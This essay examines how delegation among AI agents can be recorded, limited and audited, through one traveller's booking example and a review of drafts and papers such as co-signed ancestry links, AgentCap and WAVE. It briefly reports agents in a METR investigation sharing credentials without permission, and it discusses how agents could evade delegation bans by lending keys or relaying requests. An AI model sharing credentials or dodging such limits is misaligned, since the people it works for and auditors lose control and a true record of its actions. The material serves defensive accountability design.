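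Some verifiers won't report. An airline has a good reason to keep the chain behind a purchase, since Alice may later claim that she never authorised it. A website that only shows fares has much less reason to store anything, let alone publish it. If the log has no entry, Alice can't tell whether the website received no request or didn't report one. Her card statement would reveal an unreported purchase but not an unreported search.

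Signed replies would help with this. *Delegated Authority Evaluations* (Zagidulin and Caballero, 2026) describes a system called KYA-OS in which the server signs every response together with a hash of the request. If the airline did this, the fare checker would have proof that the airline had handled its search, and could report the search if the airline didn't. Alice would miss the search only if neither reported it.

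### The auditing architecture draft

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that users, agents and services all keep records. In its example, a user asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. To get a refund, the user needs to know which of the three agents was at fault.

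The airline's copy of the chain might not settle this, because the expensive ticket could be within every agent's limits. An investigator would also need to know what the user asked for and what each agent asked the next one to do. In the draft, the user's software therefore records prompts and approvals, the agents record their actions and delegations, and the services record the requests they receive. All the records for one task share an identifier, and each refers to the event that led to it. For Alice's flight, they might look like this:

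```
record   written by     event                                         follows from
r1       Alice's app    Alice asks for a cheap flight                 -
r2       planner        delegates flight.* to the flight agent        r1
r3       flight agent   delegates flight.search to the fare checker   r2
r4       airline        fare checker searches for fares               r3
```

An investigator could start from the airline's record and follow the last column back to Alice's request. The planner would also record its grant to the hotel agent, so the records could include unused branches, which don't appear in the airline's copies of chains. But the planner would have to record its grants truthfully, and Kühlewind and Birkholz accept that an agent's records about itself can't convince a third party on their own.

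The airline's record is better evidence than the flight agent's own report. The first version of the draft *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (May 2026) specifies that services record each request as they received it, regardless of what the agent reports. If the flight agent claims it allowed only searches, but the airline kept a grant signed by the flight agent that also allowed purchases, the investigator should rely on the grant.

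Under the draft, the records would normally go to a store separate from the agents, and optionally to a public log. The September version adds an alternative in which each agent keeps its own store and sends copies of its records to the agents it works with. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that this means trusting the agents' operators more. But two companies would then hold each record, so neither could quietly delete the only copy.

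They call auditing "inherently post-hoc" and leave real-time enforcement out of scope. In the May version, they also concede that the design doesn't solve the problem of a service, such as a website, that refuses to record what happened, or of operators who all collude.

The draft is an individual submission by engineers at Ericsson and Fraunhofer SIT and expires on 11 March 2027. There is some interest in taking the work further. The IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, a request for a meeting session, sets aside 45 minutes to discuss a proposed charter.

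### Keeping records that people can still check

A dispute may start months after the trip, when some keys have changed and some servers are gone. In *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging*, Alshammari and Bahsi (2026) propose saving a bundle of evidence for each message. The bundle can contain the signed message, a proof that the message is in a log, the delegation chain and a receipt signed by the recipient. A program later checks the bundle offline against a policy that lists the required evidence.

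Along with the chain for Alice's flight, the airline would have to save the agents' public keys, the dates on which each key was valid, and any revocations. Without these, an investigator in December couldn't tell whether the flight agent's key was still valid on 12 June. KYA-OS requests contain only a pointer to a chain stored in a registry, so an airline that saved the request alone might find later that the registry no longer had the chain.

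Alshammari and Bahsi tested a prototype on 1,200 valid bundles from 300 invented healthcare cases. In a separate test, it rejected all 17 faulty cases. The prototype doesn't check the list of public keys, so somebody still has to establish that the list was right at the time. The researchers also warn that a log entry doesn't prove the recipient got the message, so they require a receipt signed by the recipient.

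### How far to believe a chain

Even a well-preserved chain can be false if the wrong party was able to sign it. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a study from August, compare three ways for an agent to prove which agent it was working for. In their setting, the company that runs an agent holds its key and signs a record of each output. The record identifies the parent, the agent that delegated the work, in one of these ways:

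- **Linked list.** The child's company includes a hash of the parent's record and signs the result.
- **Merkle chain.** The child's company includes the root of a Merkle tree built from all the earlier records in the chain, and signs the result.
- **Co-signed link.** Both companies sign a statement that contains a hash of the parent's record and the contents of the child's.

As long as all the keys are safe, each method shows if somebody has removed or altered a record in the chain. Every record also includes its depth, so a verifier can tell if part of the chain is missing.

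Suppose, however, that a thief steals the fare checker's key and wants to blame the hotel agent's company for something. The thief hashes one of the hotel agent's records, puts the hash in a new record and signs it with the stolen key. With a linked list, the verifier finds a correct hash and a valid signature, so it accepts the record. The hotel agent's company never agreed to the link, but the format doesn't require it to. A Merkle chain has the same weakness, because the thief can compute the new root as easily as the hash.

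With co-signed links, the verifier also looks for a signature from the hotel agent's company on this particular link. The thief can't produce one without that company's key, so the verifier rejects the record. Liu and Yu work through other thefts too:

| Key the attacker has | What the attacker tries | Linked list or Merkle chain | Co-signed links |
|---|---|---|---|
| The child's company's | Claim a parent that never agreed | Succeeds | Fails |
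| The parent's company's | Replace the parent's record after a child has referred to it | Fails | Fails |
| That of one company running several agents in a row | Rewrite the end of the chain | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Both companies' | Invent a link between them | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Co-signing helps when the companies at the two ends of a link are independent and at least one of them is honest. It doesn't help when one company runs the agents at both ends, because that company can sign for both.

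UCAN chains already resist this attack. The parent signs each delegation and includes the child's key, so a thief with only the child's key can't invent a new parent. The thief can still use the child's real delegation until it expires. The result matters more for records that agents write about their own origins. In the auditing example, the flight agent's record refers to the planner's, but anyone with the flight agent's key could write that reference. An auditor should also check that the planner's record names the flight agent. Asor's written steps similarly don't check that the parent's holder signed the child.

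### What co-signing costs

The main drawback is that the parent's company has to be online to sign. The statement includes a hash of the child's output, so the parent can't sign until the child has produced it. In Liu and Yu's live test, the child had already called a tool and written its answer by then. By refusing to sign, the parent could deny the child a valid record but couldn't prevent the work. Co-signing in this form is therefore good evidence of who delegated to whom, but it can't serve as permission to start.

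Checking ancestry takes little computing time. On a laptop, the average check took 24.3 microseconds for linked lists, 72.7 for Merkle chains and 499.2 for co-signed links. The paper's abstract gives these as times per hop, but its results section gives them as averages at a depth of five, so a single hop may take less time. The figures exclude the checks on each record's main signature and output.

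The live test ran a parent agent, a child agent and a tool server as separate programs on one computer, with 30 tasks for each method. A task took 770.8 milliseconds on average without evidence and 813.1 with co-signed links, an increase of 5.5%. Tasks with linked lists took 826.2 milliseconds, even though linked lists need less work than co-signed links, so some of the differences are probably noise. The language model alone took 681.3 milliseconds in the co-signed runs.

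That test included no delays between distant companies. In another test, on three Amazon servers in separate data-centre zones, creating a co-signed record took 3.7 milliseconds on average and checking it fully took 5.0. This adds little delay for an agent that already waits most of a second for its model, provided that the parent is still available to sign.

### Limiting the tree from the first grant

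Alice may prefer to restrict delegation from the start. If her grant forbids the planner to delegate and the airline enforces this, every valid request must come with proof of the planner's key. Her grant to the planner would then be the only valid one, and a first-grant log would contain it. If she allows one further hop, the log won't identify the planner's helpers, but readers will know that the helpers can't delegate further.

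The designers of Simple Public Key Infrastructure (SPKI), a system of signed permissions that UCAN cites as its direct ancestor, argued about such limits in the 1990s. *SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison, 1999) describes three camps. One wanted no control over delegation, another wanted a yes/no flag in each certificate, and the third wanted a numeric limit on its depth.

Supporters of the flag argued that some permissions depend on a direct relationship. In the SPKI example, the US Commerce Department lets manufacturers declare cryptographic software fit for export. The department would want a legal agreement with each manufacturer, so it wouldn't let a manufacturer pass the permission on. Those who favored a depth number argued that it would stop permissions from spreading too far.

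The original design had a depth number, but the group chose the flag. Nobody could predict the right depth, because a user might always need one more level, for example to create a temporary key for a laptop. A depth limit also does little to stop permissions from spreading if each holder can delegate to any number of others. Even with a maximum depth of two, Alice's planner could delegate to a thousand agents.

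Both objections apply to AI agents, perhaps more strongly. An agent that makes a new key for each session could use up a hop without involving anyone new, and agents often choose their helpers in the middle of a task. But Alice can set a generous maximum. A limit of five hops would rarely interfere with booking a trip, and it would still stop a faulty agent from delegating to a copy of itself over and over.

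According to Zagidulin and Caballero, UCAN and KYA-OS have no standard way to forbid further delegation. A service can refuse chains above a certain length, but Alice can't set that limit, and another service may accept the same chain. In a draft format called dSD-JWT, however, each grant normally includes the key that must sign the next one, and leaving this key out ends the chain.

AAuth, another draft protocol, lets an agent have sub-agents but doesn't let those have sub-agents of their own. For deeper chains, each agent must get its own grant from a server that represents the user. Agents can't delegate offline at any depth, but the user's server can record the delegations.

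### Rules about kinds of agent

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) go further in *AGENTCAP* and limit which kinds of agent may delegate to which. Their system, AgentCap, checks every call at a gateway between the agents and their tools. One rule in the policy for a banking assistant lets supervisor agents delegate to worker agents, to a maximum depth of three, but doesn't let a worker receive more authority than its supervisor has.

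AgentCap blocks any delegation that no rule permits. If this were the only delegation rule, a worker couldn't delegate to anyone, and chains would end after one hop despite the maximum of three. The depth limit has an effect only if other rules let workers delegate too.

Each token also contains the number of further hops allowed, which must be lower than its parent's. If the planner's token allowed two more hops, the flight agent's could allow one and the fare checker's none. The planner could set the flight agent's number to zero, which would stop the flight agent from delegating. Asor's written steps would ignore this lower limit.

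In the researchers' tests, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to expand delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. Verifying a three-level chain typically took 151.4 microseconds. Most of the other tests measured how well AgentCap blocks prompt injection, so they provide little evidence about whether rules on delegation help.

For Alice, the harder problem is knowing what kind of agent she is dealing with. AgentCap relies on the policy and settings of a single deployment, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave delegation across separately run agents to future work. If the fare checker comes from another company, the airline needs a statement from someone it trusts that this key belongs to a fare-checking agent. Otherwise, an agent could avoid the rule by calling itself a worker.

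### Limits that need shared state

The airline can enforce some of Alice's limits with only the chain in front of it. For others, it needs information that no single chain contains:

| Limit in Alice's grant | What the airline needs besides the chain |
|---|---|
| No further delegation | Nothing |
| Maximum depth | Nothing |
| Only the recipients Alice lists | Nothing |
| Only certain kinds of agent | A trusted statement of each agent's kind |
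| Maximum fan-out | A count of each agent's helpers, shared with other verifiers |
| Maximum total spending | A running total, shared with other verifiers |

Suppose Alice lets the planner have at most two helpers. The planner delegates to a flight agent, a hotel agent and a car-hire agent. The airline, the hotel and the car-hire company each see one helper, so each thinks the planner is within its limit. Liu and Yu limit the number of helpers with a signed limit and a count that the verifier keeps for each parent. This works when one verifier sees all the requests. The three companies would have to share a count, which still would not include helpers that never made a request.

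Alice could avoid needing a count by listing the permitted helpers' keys in her grant. The list would limit the number of helpers, and the airline could check each helper against it offline. But Alice would have to know the helpers in advance, which defeats much of the purpose of letting the planner choose them.

AgentCap has one gateway in front of all the tools, so the gateway can keep information that the tokens lack. It checks for revocations and tracks how many calls each token has left. But the delegation rule compares each child's allowance only with its parent's, so several children could together exceed the parent's allowance unless the gateway also adds up their calls.

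### Do bans make things worse?

One objection to all these limits is that agents can get around them. SPKI's no-control camp argued that someone forbidden to delegate can lend out a private key or sign requests for someone else. A ban on delegation would then achieve nothing and might encourage bad security habits.

Zagidulin and Caballero make the same argument about AI agents in their report for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group. They call forbidding re-delegation a widely recognised mistake in systems of this type, because "a prohibition only pushes the delegation out of view," so they don't fault a format that has no way to express a ban. The foundation's working group agreed on the report in November 2026, but its steering committee has yet to approve it.

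The harm from a ban on re-delegation depends on which workaround the agent chooses. If the flight agent relays the fare checker's searches, Alice no longer knows about the fare checker, but the flight agent can still refuse a request to buy something. If the flight agent hands over its private key, the fare checker can spend $300 even though it only needs to look up prices. A proper grant would have been visible to Alice and given the fare checker less authority. Lending a key is plausible, since the OpenAI agents that METR investigated shared working credentials without anyone's permission.

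According to Ellison, the SPKI group replied that users might value their keys too much to lend them, or that the keys might be locked in hardware that prevents copying. The group accepted that a user could still sign requests for others, but thought a lack of network connectivity might make this difficult.

This reply is only partly convincing for agents. The company that runs an agent might fear losing the agent's key, but the agent itself doesn't. Hardware is more promising, and Zagidulin and Caballero themselves recommend keeping keys outside the agent, in a more predictable program that signs for it. That would prevent the flight agent from giving its key away, but the agent could still relay requests. The point about connectivity is weak today, because an agent that books flights is online almost by definition.

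A ban on delegation can still be worthwhile if some agents ignore it. The Commerce Department wanted a direct agreement with each manufacturer so that it would know whom to hold responsible. Similarly, if Alice bans delegation and the planner relays requests for others, the requests carry the planner's signature and its operator has broken her terms. A ban also stops well-behaved software from delegating by default, which may be more common than deliberate evasion.

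Zagidulin and Caballero suggest a softer option than a ban, in which the grant states a preference against delegating outside, say, a particular company. Services would still accept requests from an agent that did so, and ideally the agent would record its reason. This would keep the delegation visible, but none of the systems they reviewed supports it. They also list depth limits among the features that current formats need but lack. This is slightly inconsistent with their objection to bans, since the last agent allowed under a depth limit is also forbidden to delegate and has the same reason to lend its key.

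It seems sensible for Alice to be stricter about buying tickets than about searching for fares. She could forbid agents to pass on the right to buy, at least if their keys are in hardware, because a relayed purchase would still have to go through an agent whose operator is answerable to her. She could let them delegate fare searches freely and ask the airline to record the chains. Banning delegated searches would protect her from very little and would give the flight agent a reason to share a key that can also buy tickets.

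## Keeping chains visible without making them public

If a log held every grant in plain text, Alice's monitor could find the fare checker, but so could everyone else. The dispute over web certificates was mostly about exposing names such as "payroll". A grant reveals more than a name, because it shows who is working for whom, on what, and within what budget.

### What strangers could learn

Suppose Alice's trip is in a public log. A stalker who knows her key learns that on 12 June she is booking a flight and a hotel. If the flight agent's grant covers only flights to Lisbon on 3 July, the stalker also learns where she will be. The more narrowly an agent limits a grant, the more the grant reveals about the task, which is an awkward side effect of attenuation.

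A public log would expose companies too. Competitors of the planner's operator could see which fare checkers it uses and when it changes supplier, and a fare checker's competitors could list its customers. If a manufacturer's agents start delegating patent searches and then delegate work to a law firm's agent, a rival could guess that an invention is coming. Andersen (2019), in *Decentralized Authorization with Private Delegation*, points out that permissions reveal which devices and services an organisation runs, and that the pattern of delegation reveals how it is organised. Hicks (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of transparency logs, notes that companies are very reluctant to disclose anything they can call commercially confidential unless compelled. Few companies might therefore join a fully public log voluntarily.

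Log entries that show keys can reveal what people and businesses are doing, even if the text of the grants is hidden. Suppose Alice's key appears in the log every weekday at 7:30, when an agent sorts her email, and then disappears for two weeks in July. She is probably on holiday. A fare checker that received 40,000 grants in June and 25,000 in July has probably lost business. The log's operator could blur the timing by adding entries in large batches, but agents that need a proof would wait longer. Fake entries would blur the counts, but they would increase the number of entries in the log.

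### Logging only a hash

The simplest way to hide a grant is to log only a salted hash of it. The fare checker would send the airline the grant, the salt and an inclusion proof. The airline could still require every grant to be logged, and an investigator who received the grant and salt months later could confirm that the grant existed by the time its hash was logged. The reference to the parent grant should also be hidden inside the hash, or strangers could draw the whole delegation tree without knowing any grant's contents.

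However, a monitor can only count the entries and check that nobody has changed them. It can't find the grants that descend from Alice's or notice that the planner has given somebody permission to transfer her airline miles. Alice finds out about the fare checker only if somebody tells her.

A hash would also let the planner log two grants to the flight agent, one with a $300 limit and one with a $500 limit, and later reveal whichever suits it. Both would have genuine timestamps, so the log would prove that the revealed grant existed but not that it was the only one.

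### Showing each verifier part of the chain

In OAuth token exchange, the server that issues a token can choose which agents the airline sees. The actor-chain draft by Prasad and colleagues, in its June 2026 version, defines six profiles for this, which combine three levels of disclosure with two kinds of evidence. When the fare checker contacts the airline, its token could name these agents:

| Disclosure | Agents named in the token |
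|---|---|
| Full | The planner, the flight agent and the fare checker |
| Subset | Any of the three that the server selects, in order, or none |
| Actor-only | The fare checker |

The draft's examples are an emergency change to critical infrastructure for full disclosure, a regulated merger review for subset disclosure, and a bank's wire payments for actor-only disclosure.

Each level has a declared and a verified profile. In a declared profile, the airline trusts the server's claim that the chain is continuous. In a verified profile, each agent also signs a step proof that ties the agent to the workflow, the agents it was allowed to see and the next recipient. The token contains a running commitment, signed by the server, that links the hash of the latest step proof to everything before it. This lets the airline check that the history is continuous without seeing the hidden names.

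The verified form is probably more useful to an investigator than to the airline. In the May version, Prasad and colleagues explain that the hash of a step proof can establish what the agent signed only if somebody has kept the proof itself. They also acknowledge that a dishonest agent and its own server could together produce an invalid token.

The airline isn't supposed to guess at hidden agents or assume that two named agents dealt with each other directly. If the airline's rules depend on earlier agents, the server has to name those agents. But the fare checker carries the token to the airline and can read it, so the token can't name an agent that the fare checker isn't allowed to know about.

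The profiles hide names better than they hide connections. A workflow keeps one random identifier throughout, and tokens for different branches may share it. If the airline and the hotel compared tokens, they could tell that a fare search and a room booking belonged to the same trip, even under actor-only disclosure. The server may keep the full history, but Alice can see it only if the company running the server lets her. The draft is an individual submission and expires on 17 December 2026.

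### WAVE: encrypted grants in public storage

WAVE keeps every grant in storage that anyone can read, but encrypts most of their contents. Andersen, Kumar and colleagues (2019) designed it so that no central service can see or change permissions, and anyone can delegate part of their own. They built it mainly to control devices in buildings.

The storage has to do something that a certificate log can't. To revoke a WAVE grant, its issuer publishes a secret that matches a hash in the grant. The airline then needs proof that nobody has published the secret, and a certificate log can prove only that an entry is present. Andersen describes a combination of three Merkle trees:

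- The operation log records every addition in order.
- The object map indexes everything by its hash, and can prove that an object is or isn't there.
- The map root log records the root of every version of the object map.

Suppose the storage operator hides a revocation while the airline is checking the fare checker's grant, then restores it. The current object map looks correct, but the map root log still contains the root of the false version. The airline reports the latest root of this log to an independent auditor, perhaps once a day. The auditor replays the operation log, rebuilds each version of the map and finds the one that doesn't match. This exposes a dishonest operator but doesn't stop one, and daily reports would be too slow for a one-day grant.

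In Andersen's tests, storing or fetching a 2 KB object took about 10 milliseconds, including the time to make and check the proofs. A single server began to slow down at about 110 writes a second. The million tasks a day in the earlier example would produce 301 grants a second, which would require at least three servers. The servers don't have to coordinate, so adding more is fairly easy.

### How a recipient finds the grants above its own

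The fare checker has to show the airline a chain that starts with Alice, so it must be able to read the grants above its own. The flight agent could send copies, but Alice might renew the planner's grant later, when the flight agent is offline. WAVE's solution is reverse-discoverable encryption, in which each grant contains a key that opens the grants above it. A simplified version works like this:

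```
grant                           opens with            contains
Alice to planner                planner's key         -
planner to flight agent         flight agent's key    planner's key
flight agent to fare checker    fare checker's key    flight agent's key
```

The fare checker opens its own grant and finds the flight agent's key. It uses that key to open the planner's grant to the flight agent, which contains the planner's key, and then uses the planner's key to open Alice's grant. If Alice renews her grant, the fare checker can open the new one without help from another agent. These keys only decrypt grants. The agents sign with separate keys, so the fare checker can't delegate in the planner's name.

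In the simplified version, if the planner also works for Bob, the fare checker could use the planner's key to read Bob's grants. The full version therefore makes a grant's permissions and dates part of the encryption. The planner gives the flight agent keys that open a grant to the planner only if its permissions are compatible and its dates overlap. Anyone can encrypt a grant for such a key before the key exists, so grants can still be made in any order. Each participant generates its own keys, so no central authority can decrypt everything.

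Andersen, Kumar and colleagues' slides for *WAVE* use an office building as an example. The owner gives a tenant company's chief executive access to floors 3 and 4 in separate grants. The executive grants floor 3 access to that floor's manager, who grants it to a heating controller. The controller can open the floor 3 grants above its own. It can't open the owner's floor 4 grant to the executive, or a floor 3 grant to the cleaners, who aren't in its chain.

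The match between permissions is loose because it uses only the first part of a resource's name. If that part were "travel", the fare checker could also read a grant from Alice to the planner for train tickets. Revocation doesn't take back the keys, so a revoked fare checker could keep reading new grants above it until the dates no longer overlapped. Andersen therefore suggests short expiry times and frequent renewal.

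### Who can see the chain in WAVE

For Alice's trip, each party could see the following:

| Party | What it can see |
|---|---|
| Anyone | Each recipient's key and a hash used for revocation |
| Storage operator | The same, plus when entries arrive and which ones people fetch |
| Fare checker | Its own grant and the two above it |
| Hotel agent | Its own grant and Alice's |
| Planner | Alice's grant and the two it made |
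| Alice | The grant she made |
| Airline | The chain that the fare checker presents |

Since recipients' keys are in plain text, a competitor could still count the grants made to the fare checker, though it couldn't tell who made them. The storage operator can probably learn more, because the fare checker assembles its chain by fetching the grants made to itself, then those made to the flight agent, then those made to the planner. By watching these requests, the operator could guess the chain without decrypting anything. Andersen leaves preventing this leak to other tools, such as the anonymity network Tor.

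Alice can set a maximum depth for the tree, but she can't see who is in it below her own grant. Andersen chose this deliberately, because a building's owner shouldn't see how a tenant divides access among its staff. But the same rule stops a chief executive from seeing what a team leader passes on, and would help an employee who secretly gave a friend access to the company's systems. Andersen had no general solution, because the same delegation could be harmless if a customer were sharing a document.

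Andersen considered a fix but didn't build it. Each new grant would include a copy of its keys that only the resource's owner could decrypt, and the storage would notify the owner. If the encryption always gave the same output for the same input, other people could check that the copy was genuine.

This unbuilt fix is probably the most useful idea in WAVE for Alice. She would learn about the fare checker and the hotel agent even if neither ever made a request, without strangers learning about them too. If the airline refused grants that lacked a valid copy for her, the agents couldn't leave her out. They could still relay requests for one another or share keys.

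### WAVE's speed and its record in use

On a laptop, creating a grant took 44 milliseconds, and decrypting one from further up the chain took about 6. In a second set of tests, which included the rest of the software, creating a grant took 78 milliseconds and processing a new one from further up the chain took 81. Most of the work of creating a grant is generating about 120 keys to cover the possible start and end dates of the grants above it. Verifying a chain of three grants took 3.6 milliseconds, compared with 0.3 for an ordinary signed OAuth token.

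Andersen argued that these times don't matter because people take much longer to decide on a new permission. That doesn't apply to agents, which might make several grants a minute, but 80 milliseconds would still hardly slow them. Size may be a bigger problem, since a WAVE proof can be hundreds of kilobytes, far over the usual 8 KB limit on headers. WAVE's own messaging software gets around this by sending a proof once and then only its hash.

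*5G-WAVE* (Sharma, Atalay and colleagues, 2024) used WAVE to authorise requests between the programs that run a 5G mobile network. WAVE added 155 milliseconds to each request in the test network, and the delay grew 1.4-fold when the network was ten times larger.

Andersen and colleagues report that WAVE had controlled 800 devices over two years. In their slides, they mention more than 200 devices in 20 buildings, and "various versions" over three years. Earlier versions stored grants on a blockchain, which was too slow. The record therefore supports the general approach more than the final design. Permissions in a building also probably change much less often than agents' grants would.

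### Proving authority without showing the path

Delegatable anonymous credentials have the opposite aim from a delegation record, because they hide the agents between the fare checker and the source of its authority. The fare checker can still prove that this source is one the airline trusts, using zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The airline would learn that the fare checker may search fares and that no agent had widened the permission, but not who the planner and the flight agent were.

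WAVE includes a cruder version. A device can prove that it has some permission within a broad category, such as a building, without revealing who it is. Message routers can use this to discard unauthorised traffic, and the final recipient then checks a full proof.

In earlier schemes, the holder of a credential usually has to store or process something for every hop, so its proofs can grow with the chain and the holder can tell how long the chain is. *PCC* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces this material with a single proof. When the flight agent delegates, its software verifies the proof it received and that the new permissions are a subset of the old ones, then makes a new proof that covers both checks. The fare checker receives only the latest proof, so it can't tell how many agents came before.

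Wang and colleagues give a commercial reason for hiding the chain from the agent that uses it. In their example, a manager arranges loans using borrowing rights that came through several intermediaries. If the manager could see all the intermediaries, it might bypass one to save a fee, or turn down an eligible loan because of an apparent link to a sensitive country. Similarly, a fare checker that knew about the planner might offer to work for it directly, bypassing the flight agent.

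Wang and colleagues tested two versions on consumer hardware. One produces a 7.3 KB proof that takes 35 to 36 milliseconds to verify. The other, designed to withstand quantum computers, produces a 157.9 KB proof that takes 3.8 milliseconds to verify, and each delegation takes 1.03 seconds. Proof sizes and verification times stayed the same for chains of up to 16 hops. A second per delegation is acceptable for a task that lasts several minutes, though a planner that made ten grants in sequence would need about ten seconds. The 7.3 KB proof would just fit within the limit on headers, but the usual conversion to text adds a third to its size and would put it over the limit.

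The main drawback of hiding the chain is reduced accountability. If the fare checker misuses Alice's details, the airline can show that the checker had permission but not who chose it. In principle, Alice could still reconstruct the chain without the airline seeing it if each agent left her an encrypted copy of its grant and the proof included a check that the copy was there. The extra check would make each delegation slower.

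### Who needs to see what

Alice has the best claim to see the whole tree, including grants that nobody uses, because the agents are using her authority. The planner's operator may object that its suppliers are a trade secret. That objection seems weak when another company gets access to her money or personal details. It is stronger when the operator only divides the work among its own agents. Alice could reasonably see one entry for each company, as long as the company keeps the details in case of an investigation.

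The airline needs to know that the request is within Alice's limits and that nobody has revoked the grants behind it. For a fare search, it has little reason to know about the planner or the flight agent. For a purchase, it should keep either the full chain or an encrypted copy that an investigator could open.

An investigator needs the full chain behind a disputed request, with reliable dates, but not everyone else's grants. Alice can usually supply the chain if she has her own copies, but she might lose her key or be the suspect. Andersen notes that WAVE leaves no central provider to subpoena. An independent organisation could hold a second key to the grants, but anyone who broke into it could read them all, which is the kind of risk WAVE was meant to avoid.

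The public only needs to be able to check that the log's operator hasn't removed entries or shown different people different versions, and salted hashes or encrypted grants are enough for that. The drawback is that strangers can't spot a bad grant for Alice, as they sometimes can with a bad certificate. Hicks cites research which found that publishing information doesn't make anyone accountable unless somebody can act on it. Few people would read 26 grants for every trip they book, so Alice would need software that opens her copies and alerts her when, for example, a company she has never dealt with gets permission to spend her money.
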